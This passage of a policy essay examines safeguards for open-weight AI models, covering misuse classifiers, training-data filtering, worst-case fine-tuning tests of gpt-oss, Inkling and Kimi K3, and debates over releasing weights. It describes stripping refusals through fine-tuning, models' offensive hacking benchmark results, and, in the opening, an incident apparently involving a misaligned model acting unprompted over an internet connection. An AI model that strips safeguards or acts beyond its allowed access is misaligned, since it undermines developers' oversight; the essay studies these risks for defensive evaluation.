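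No user had asked for this, so a list of harmful requests would not have included it. Anthropic's list did include misaligned models, which broadly covers the incident. But an entry that broad gives a developer no examples to train against, and it didn't lead anyone to turn off the internet connection beforehand. AISI no longer leaves the connection on by default.

Neither case involved a criminal using a public model, so both are only indirect evidence about misuse. Better evidence would come from specific forecasts made before the event. In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and co-authors, which ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen. If one does happen, people will be able to check these predictions against it, whereas an entry such as "cyber misuse" would fit almost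 any attack on a computer.

### Adding a harm after release

A hosted service can launch before its list of misuses is complete. When staff discover a new kind of misuse, they can write examples of it, train a classifier on them and place the classifier in front of the existing model. It then applies to every customer's next request.

Anthropic's handling of cyber misuse shows how this works. For Mythos Preview, it set up probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. They looked for three categories of use:

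- **Prohibited use**, such as developing computer worms, which almost never has an innocent purpose.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, which has some innocent purposes but could do significant harm.
- **Dual use**, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which is usually innocent.

Anthropic did not block any of these for the vetted organisations with access to Mythos Preview. For later models on general release, it planned to block the first category and, in many or most cases, the second. By October 2026, it was saying that it deployed cyber safeguards with general-release models such as Claude Fable 5. The proofs by Ball and colleagues concern filters outside the model, so they don't directly apply to probes, which read the model's internal signals.

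This ability to respond has limits. Staff have to notice the misuse first, which is hard if an attacker splits it across unconnected accounts, and a new classifier can't undo harm already done.

Developers of an open-weight model need to list the misuses they want to prevent before release, because later corrections don't reach the copies people already have. If they use refusal training or unlearning, they can add to the list until the day of release. Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard, but it requires the list before pretraining begins.

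Data filtering has to be done before pretraining, which is a serious problem when abilities appear unexpectedly. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026, and the jump in hacking ability became clear in testing. If Anthropic had been planning to publish the weights and rely on data filtering, it would have learned what to filter only after pretraining. It would then have had to pay for pretraining again, with no assurance that filtering would work on a skill so close to ordinary programming.

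### Looking only for the worst harms

The best reply to all this is that developers don't need a complete list, because most of the harms they forget will be minor. Red-teamers, who test a model by trying to get it to do harm, only have to find the few that would be disastrous. Anthropic takes this approach to biology and chemistry, concentrating on the risks with the largest consequences. For regulatory purposes, it defines catastrophic risk as foreseeable large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in damage.

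The Mythos case supports this reply. Testers found the model's most worrying ability before release, even though the formal policy did not list it separately, and Anthropic changed its plans as a result. A mathematical proof that some harmful outputs will always get past a filter is a weak objection to a process in which developers test a model before release and change their plans based on what they find.

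The worst harms can be the sum of many smaller ones. If criminals used a model to steal $1,000 from each of a million people, they would take $1 billion, but no single request would look catastrophic to a tester. Testers are also running out of hard tests. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on nearly all of Anthropic's existing cyber evaluations, and the company says its judgments of what models can do increasingly depend on subjective impressions.

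Finding a harm is also only useful if the developer can act on it. An Anthropic official told Axios in April 2026 that other companies would release models with similar powers within 6 to 18 months. If testers find such powers in a model whose developer intends to publish the weights, a filter or classifier will not contain them, because users can switch it off. No experiment described so far has removed hacking ability from a capable model while leaving its programming ability intact. Until one does, the developer's only dependable response is to keep the weights private.

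## Tests of open-weight models at release

A developer about to publish a large model can test that model directly instead of relying on results from small ones. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer assumes that someone will remove every safeguard, so it trains its own finished model to be as dangerous as possible and measures the result. If the model still can't do much harm, it matters less whether the safeguards would have held. OpenAI published a detailed test of this kind with gpt-oss in August 2025. Thinking Machines, another US company, ran one on its Inkling models in July 2026.

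### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this leaves out what an attacker could do by retraining the model. They therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves, as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

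The researchers started with a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b. The model has about 117 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion for any one token, a common design called a mixture of experts. They first trained a version that refused almost nothing and lost none of its general ability. They then trained two models to perform as well as possible, one in biology with a web browser and the other in cybersecurity.

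Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team compared its fine-tuned models with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows the main biology results.

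| Test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | 20% | Higher | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
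| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly better than all three |

The fine-tuned model was one point better than o3 on the second test and worse on the other three. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which uses the final version of the model, o3 did better on the second test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more sets of questions. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a browser.

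Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking ability much less. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions and tested it on harder, professional-level ones, where it scored 3 percentage points below o3. Neither model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would be hard to make unnoticed on a live system.

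The paper's explanation for the difference between biology and cybersecurity is quite convincing. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In cybersecurity, the original model hadn't refused the test questions, and browsing helped only 4% of the time. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches. Extra training in hacking did little to fix these faults, but better general-purpose software for running AI agents might help.

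OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either subject. The company released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Wallace and colleagues judged that it added little to the risk from models already available. They had not fine-tuned the other open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

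The open-weight models used for comparison also changed during the work. The main one at first was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open-weight models in biology therefore rested partly on models that other companies had released a few weeks earlier.

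### Objections from outside reviewers

SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. It could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft, though METR writes that its conclusions stayed the same.

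METR's main objection was that OpenAI had never published clear criteria for classing a model as High. This matters because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so the classification could depend heavily on one test. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them or explain its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall, but not whether o3 was far below the threshold or just under it. OpenAI had treated a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology only a few weeks before.

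At METR's suggestion, OpenAI strengthened its ProtocolQA test by adding training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA. The model still fell short of the experts. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused because this would have left a large gap in its assessment.

OpenAI also declined to measure how well gpt-oss could fill in for closed models on questions they refuse, which is similar to splitting a harmful task between two models, as described earlier. OpenAI reasoned that closed models seldom refuse the harmless proxy questions in most of its tests, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks. The reasoning is fair for those questions, but it leaves this kind of misuse untested.

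OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider groups with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Even if the start-up meant no harm, anyone could then use the improved model without paying for the training.

### The filter in gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss. It reused its GPT-4o filters, which remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and focused especially on hazardous biological knowledge. It also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Few developers of large open-weight models have described a filter against specified misuse, and OpenAI's description is only a few sentences long.

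To measure the filter's effect, OpenAI would have needed a second version of gpt-oss trained in the same way on unfiltered data. Wallace and colleagues instead compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general benchmarks. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology because OpenAI had not halved the biology text in its training data. But once they had removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

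This is weak evidence about filtering. The two models presumably differ in many other ways, any of which could hide a loss of biological knowledge. The comparison also concerns the halved datasets rather than the weapons filter. If o4-mini's data went through a similar filter, the comparison can't show the weapons filter's effect. Halving the biology data still leaves a great deal of it, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filter removed nearly all the text on its subject.

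Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That may be true of the ordinary biology text that OpenAI halved. But they didn't try restoring the documents that the weapons filter had removed, and they acknowledge that doing so might have improved the model further. Their attacker had far more computing power than O'Brien and colleagues used, but did not use the kind of training most likely to undo a filter. The browser may have supplied some of the missing facts, just as the *Deep Ignorance* models regained performance when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. The published results don't show how much of the browser's benefit came from replacing filtered knowledge.

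OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model in two sizes. According to TechInformed, the company fine-tuned it from gpt-oss to classify text under any safety policy a developer supplies. The reported test measures how accurately it applies several policies at once. That is relevant to people building filters around other models, but it does not show whether filtering the training data works at this size.

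### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Inkling came out on 15 July 2026 with 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion per token. Inkling-Small followed on 30 July; it has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) sets out a policy of releasing models in stages and describes three kinds of test.

Its own staff tested for dangerous knowledge and skills in weapons-related science and cybersecurity, for more general misuse, and for harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. On all of these, both models were in line with other open-weight models. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release:

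- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, including conversations about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons-related science and cybersecurity.
- Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive people or sabotage their work.

In the third test, a fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines evaluated versions of Inkling with suppressed refusals to estimate the worst the model could do without its safeguards (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models. Its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the smaller model.

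The conclusion is plausible, because stronger open-weight models were already available. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well models complete tasks by typing commands to a computer, Inkling scored 63.8% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. The company also recognised that such comparisons are not enough, and considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make a harmful ability easier to use.

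Outsiders can check less than they could with gpt-oss. The model cards contain no scores for dangerous abilities, before or after fine-tuning. Their safety scores measure how the released versions respond to harmful requests, which is the kind of evidence Wallace and colleagues considered inadequate for open weights. On one set of adversarial prompts, for example, Inkling scored 78%, compared with 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96% for the closed model Claude Fable 5.

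The cards also describe only suppressing the model's refusals, not training it to be better at biology or hacking. If the company did nothing more, its test was considerably weaker than OpenAI's.

Thinking Machines reports only that it processed the training data to remove low-quality material or "to advance safety or other objectives". It does not name any subject it removed or compare the model with one trained on unfiltered data. The company regards reducing dangerous abilities through data curation as an open research question.

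### Evaluations of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, the most prominent Chinese open-weight model of 2026, on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking.

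Kimi K3 was much further from the frontier in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), appeared on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the weights. The first test, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a complete attack. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity in June, which scored 24%. But K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

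In the second test, models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone gives it access and directs it to. They add that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

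K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The assessors had switched off the safeguards around the US models to measure their full ability, but K3 apparently had few such safeguards.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports somewhat more worrying results. Irregular ran its own copy of the model on three sets of tests, ranging from short technical tasks to open-ended research on real software. K3 did well on the short tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. This doesn't contradict the government result, because ExploitBench requires the hardest kind of exploit against a very well-defended target. But the two assessments, read separately, could leave quite different impressions of the model.

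Neither result comes from a worst-case fine-tuning test. AISI recommends such tests for open-weight models, arguing that putting questions to a model doesn't reveal the risks of modifying it. The K3 assessment, which is labeled preliminary, reports no fine-tuning and covers only cybersecurity. The gpt-oss study suggests that fine-tuning might add little to the hacking skills of a model that already complies, though K3 is a much stronger model. The lack of biology testing is the larger gap, because fine-tuning and a browser improved gpt-oss most in biology.

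There is less evidence about the tests Chinese developers run on their own models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, published by Transformer, reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. The assessment of K3 mentions no such test by Moonshot, or any filtering of the model's training data. Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, helped write the risk management framework by Tse and colleagues, so at least one of these companies has considered the problem in detail, though this does not show that it tested its own models.

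Training data filtering is hard to verify for any company's model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Without it, outsiders can look for gaps in a model's knowledge but can't tell whether a filter caused them.

### Limits of a worst-case test

Testing the actual model avoids having to extrapolate from a smaller one, but the results still cover only the subjects tested. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for two subjects because it had already listed them as sources of severe harm. It did not fine-tune a version for a third category on its list, AI self-improvement, because it thought the model was too far from the threshold for extra training to matter. Fraud was not among the subjects. A developer can add subjects, but each one needs its own training data, tests and people who understand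 the field.

Fine-tuning can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but a failure to find such a capability may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the models only basic tools, and write that more elaborate software might have improved the scores. They tried several other ways to raise the cybersecurity score, but none added more than four percentage points. It is therefore less likely that they missed a large improvement, at least with the methods available in 2025.

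Few organisations could repeat the study on the same scale. Thinking Machines now offers outside researchers grants for safety work on open-weight models, but the maximum is $50,000 in credits for its fine-tuning service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*). OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend at least twenty times as much. A small grant could pay for a useful test of refusals or a narrow skill, but finding no danger on that budget would be much less reassuring.

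The results also become outdated, even though the weights stay the same. An attacker in 2026 can combine the gpt-oss weights from 2025 with better agent software, newer training methods and data written by stronger models, none of which OpenAI's testers had. Their finding that the model was poor at managing time and using tools is especially likely to become outdated, because the whole industry is trying to solve these problems. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the risk had grown, but by then the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

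### No filtered and unfiltered pair at frontier scale

None of these releases includes a controlled comparison of a large model trained on filtered and unfiltered data. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini comes closest, but the two models differ in too many other ways for it to count as controlled. The largest models of publicly known size described so far in such a comparison are still the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*.

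Refusal training is much easier to study at full size, because a developer can compare the released model with a version that complies. When OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the released model scored zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. The comparison confirms on a large model that refusals are easy to remove, as studies of small models had already found.

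The main obstacle to testing filtering is the cost of training an unfiltered twin. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on high-end chips, so a twin would have cost about $8.4 million at $4 an hour. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* puts Inkling's training data at 45 trillion tokens. With 41 billion parameters active for each token, this implies about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or 480 times as many as each *Deep Ignorance* model required. A twin of Inkling would cost nearly $40 million at the chip price and efficiency assumed earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model.

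A developer could still learn a lot from a cheaper comparison. OpenAI's smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, needed almost ten times fewer chip-hours than the larger one, so an unfiltered copy would have cost around a million dollars, about the minimum budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker. Removable modules could reduce the cost further. They would let a developer measure a built-in safeguard by testing the model it intends to publish with and without a module, instead of paying for a second pretraining run. Roland and colleagues have so far done this only with models of up to 5 billion parameters, and a model with all its modules is not quite the same as an ordinary one.

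## How the evidence enters decisions to release weights

Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines relied on a built-in safeguard when it decided to publish the weights of a large model. In July 2026 the industry began to argue publicly about how to make such decisions. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models after Kimi K3's debut, and much of the US industry signed a letter against restrictions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his position on 27 July. Much of the argument concerns trade and China, but the participants also disagree about how much a developer needs to know before releasing weights, which it can't undo.

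### Remove the dangerous abilities, then release

Roland and colleagues developed their removable modules at AE Studio, a company that funds alignment research with consulting income. Its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, now wants to base a national strategy on them. AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* summarises the argument he made in The Wall Street Journal. He calls refusals "safety theater" because the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. He argues that American developers should instead build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous abilities before release, which he says would leave Chinese models second-best.

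In a press release, AE Studio (2026) says that developers have so far had to choose between publishing a model with all its dangerous knowledge and not publishing the model at all. Rosenblatt points out that no prompt can extract knowledge that the weights don't contain.

The plan would preserve most of the benefits of open weights. It also fits the main finding of the filtering experiments, that missing knowledge is harder to restore than suppressed knowledge. And it would give ordinary businesses a good reason to stop using models with no such protection.

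But the plan goes far beyond the evidence. The press release says the method matched separately trained models "at every scale evaluated", but those models had only 50 million to 5 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier systems. The "simulated attackers" who failed to restore the knowledge had only half a million tokens of text. AE Studio also says a developer could remove knowledge of cyberattack techniques, but cybersecurity knowledge was hard to remove even from the 800-million-parameter model.

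That last result complicates a strategy that depends on having the best model. Many customers want open models for programming. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says that Reflection AI's Beam, a US open-weight model from October 2026 with 501 billion parameters, is meant for coding and agent work. If removing hacking ability also made such a model worse at programming, customers might stay with Chinese models. People planning attacks would have no reason to switch from the Chinese models in either case.

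Amodei mentioned the same research much more cautiously in *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that there "may be promising methods" for making open models safer, and gave modular training as an example. In the same sentence, he said that testing should settle whether anyone can reduce the risk of open models. The headline of AE Studio's press release presented this as a citation of its work as "a Promising Method".

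### Test every sufficiently capable model

Amodei's main proposal on misuse is mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment. He welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He opposes banning American companies from using Chinese open models, because legitimate US businesses are seldom the ones likely to misuse them.

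Under such a rule, any safeguard that works at full size would count, with no need to extrapolate from small models. A filtered model that really lacked a dangerous ability would pass, and nobody would have to decide in advance whether to favor filtering, modules or some other method.

This holds only if the testers treat the model as an attacker would. They can reasonably test a closed model with its classifiers switched on, but they have to test an open model with its refusals removed, after harmful fine-tuning and with a search tool. In his statement, Amodei does not explain how the tests would allow for this difference. Someone would also have to set a pass mark and publish it, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss.

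Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews will have no force unless governments ban the models that fail. It quotes the journalist Tony Peng making the usual objection, that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding users. The article compares this to the argument that gun control disarms only people who obey the law.

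The objection is strong against banning a model that is already public, but weaker against stopping a developer from publishing one, because a government can do that within its own borders. Amodei concedes that covering developers elsewhere would require global testing that includes China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. There is no similar prospect of cooperation on cyberattacks, where open models have advanced fastest.

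### Keep weights open and respond to demonstrated harms

The industry letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), began on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Microsoft's copy lists more than 200. Anthropic did not sign, but later signatories include Google, OpenAI, Amazon and EleutherAI, which helped build the *Deep Ignorance* filter.

The signatories argue that open weights lower prices, strengthen competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They also make three main claims about safety. Defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. Closed models can also fail or be breached, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. When many people can examine a model, more people will find its faults and develop safeguards. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms",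 not to an assumption that closed systems are safer.

Tamper-resistance research supports the claim that releasing weights helps outsiders examine models. The re-tests of RepNoise, TAR and *Deep Ignorance* all used models that the original researchers had published, and outsiders could not have run those tests on private weights.

Amodei agrees with the letter on access, competition and customer control. He disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears it helps attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending a population takes years even when things go well, as with the US programme to develop Covid vaccines.

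Both sides have money at stake. Axios reports that critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of citing safety to protect its closed models. Zhou notes that NVIDIA sells more chips when more people run their own models.

The letter's weakest point is its timing. Its signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A harm that first appears after release can therefore lead to better protection only in later models. Some harms have already appeared. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A joint report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China (2026), describes breaches at several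 of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The signatories don't say what protections should follow from cases like these.

How far the letter's signatories disagree with Amodei depends on what counts as a "demonstrated" harm. They also support rigorous evaluation and red teaming. If a dangerous ability found in a test before release counts, they are closer to Amodei than either side suggests, but they are far apart if someone has to get hurt first.

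### Widen access in stages

Thinking Machines proposes opening a model in stages, choosing at each stage the most open option that the evidence supports. A developer could begin with monitored access through its own servers, fine-tuning on those servers, or early access for vetted defenders. These stages would give organisations time to repair their systems and learn to catch attacks. A model too risky to publish today might therefore become safe enough to publish later, even if its weights stayed the same.

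*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the context of release. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* uses a biological example to show how defences could affect whether a model should be released. Its author expects many deaths from publishing models able to give serious help with biological weapons under today's defences, but thinks much better screening of DNA orders would lower the number.

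Of the four positions, only staging directly addresses harms that nobody listed. While a model is still on the developer's servers, staff can observe what people try to do with it and respond to surprises. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a stage may want to leave the training data unrestricted to see realistic misuse.

The use that staff see may not be representative, though, because someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait until the weights can be downloaded. The earlier stages also don't make the final release of the weights any more reversible. Each stage has to be long enough for defences to improve but, as Thinking Machines acknowledges, short enough for the lessons to stay relevant. Both are easier to achieve in software, where a company can install a fix within days, than in biology.

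Developers have few technical options between hosting a model and publishing it. A developer could keep some layers on its servers and give users the rest. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, and nobody understands well how much of a large model a developer would have to hide. Constant traffic between the two parts would also slow the model down.

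### Marginal risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by available models and other tools:

marginal risk = (risk if the developer releases) − (risk if it does not)

This is worth measuring because if a criminal can already download an equally useful model, keeping a second one private protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues this about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, on the grounds that closed models can supply much of the same text, foreign open models will stay available whatever US policy is, and an attacker still needs expertise, materials and a laboratory.

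The main objection to comparing a new model with those already available is that small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose five developers release models one after another, each 10% riskier than the last. Every developer can truthfully report a modest increase, yet the risk has risen by 61% in total without anyone having decided to accept that increase. The comparison also gets easier to pass because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. This happened on a small scale with gpt-oss, when two Chinese models appeared during OpenAI's tests and made gpt-oss look less exceptional.

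A regulator could prevent the drift by comparing every new model with those available on a fixed date, or by setting an absolute limit. A single developer can't prevent it, because the first four models are already public when the fifth is ready, and holding the fifth back would keep the risk at 146, not return it to 100. The objection is therefore a good reason not to make marginal risk the rule for a whole industry, but it doesn't show that any one developer has miscalculated.

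Developers can also misuse the idea by counting models that don't exist yet. If each of five companies says that another will soon publish something similar, all five may release a model that none would have released first. A fairer calculation would treat a rival's future release as a limit on how long the added risk lasts:

added harm ≈ (extra harm per year) × (years until an equivalent model appears anyway)

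Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos. If that comparison is right, publishing the weights of Mythos in April would have given attackers this capability about five months earlier. Five months is long enough to repair many of the flaws Mythos had found, though it is a short time to redesign public health defences.

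### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Ordinarily, a release counts as worthwhile if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. That test is too weak when a release cannot be undone and better evidence is expected, because it ignores the value of keeping both options open.

Waiting for more evidence can be better than releasing a model now, even when immediate release would do more good than harm on average. In an invented example, a model has an 80% chance of being safe to publish, in which case release is worth 10 units, and a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case release does 30 units of harm. The expected value of releasing it now is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. A year of research would reveal whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit of release from 10 to 8. A developer that waits would release the model only if it proved safe, for an expected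 value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 6.4 |
| The developer can recall the weights after a tenth of the harm | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Equally capable models are available, so release adds a tenth of the harm | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Delay costs 8 units instead of 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| The year brings no new evidence, and the developer then releases | 2 | 0.4 |

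The second row describes a hosted model fairly well. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence for giving any foreign person access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). No order could have disabled weights that people had already downloaded. The episode also supports the letter's complaint about dependence on suppliers, because every customer lost the models at once.

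Advocates of open weights mostly argue for the third and fourth rows. They say that equivalent models may be available anyway, and that waiting means companies pay more, researchers can't study the model, and defenders can't use it. Both arguments can be right, but they are factual claims about a particular model and need evidence. The third row doesn't apply to a model that leads all other open models in biology, even if people can already download many ordinary chatbots.

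The last row applies to both sides. Waiting is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to gather evidence. If nobody trained a large filtered model or ran a serious fine-tuning test during a year's delay, the developer would be as uncertain as before and have a less useful product.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for letting harms appear before restricting open weights, though it doubts that open weights will be sustainable in the long run. It predicts that criminals will probably cause billions of dollars of damage with hacking tools, and that governments will then act. It also expects a small bioterrorist attack to serve as a warning, because most past bioterrorists failed, with a median of zero deaths in the incidents on Wikipedia's list, and AI should make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The post notes that the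 best open models have stayed about six months behind closed ones, which would also give some notice.

The main counterargument, as the author notes, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that models may go from mildly to extremely dangerous without an attack in between. A ban after the first attack would also stop only new releases, leaving every earlier model in circulation, including any that nobody had yet used to its full ability. The strategy therefore works only if the models already public by then, even with later improvements, are too weak to cause a catastrophe. That is a fairly safe assumption for hacking, where damage builds up through many separate crimes, but a much riskier one for pandemics.

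### What current rules require

The European Union has set the most detailed expectations. In July 2025, the European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Inkling is probably just above that threshold, and every model in the filtering experiments is far below it.

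Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to evaluate such a model and to adopt safety measures that can withstand attacks, including fine-tuning. They must also consider how they will distribute the model. The code lists filtering the training data and staging access as possible measures. A developer could therefore cite data filtering as part of its case, though the code doesn't state how many fine-tuning steps, or how much spending on an attack, a safeguard must withstand.

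The United States has taken nearly the opposite approach. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which exempts lower-cost open ones. According to US media reports cited in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. An executive order from June gives the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. Open-weight models that are exempt at first may be reviewed later if their abilities jump.

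The White House had still not released the framework's text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. As reported, the framework oddly exempts models whose developers can't add safeguards after release, while reviewing those whose developers can.

Congress has focused on where models come from. On 20 November, the House committees published the findings of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warn that users can rename and adapt a model until nobody can trace its origin, and that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for sourcing models, and an inventory of the AI components in a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open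 weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees also want systematic evaluations of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

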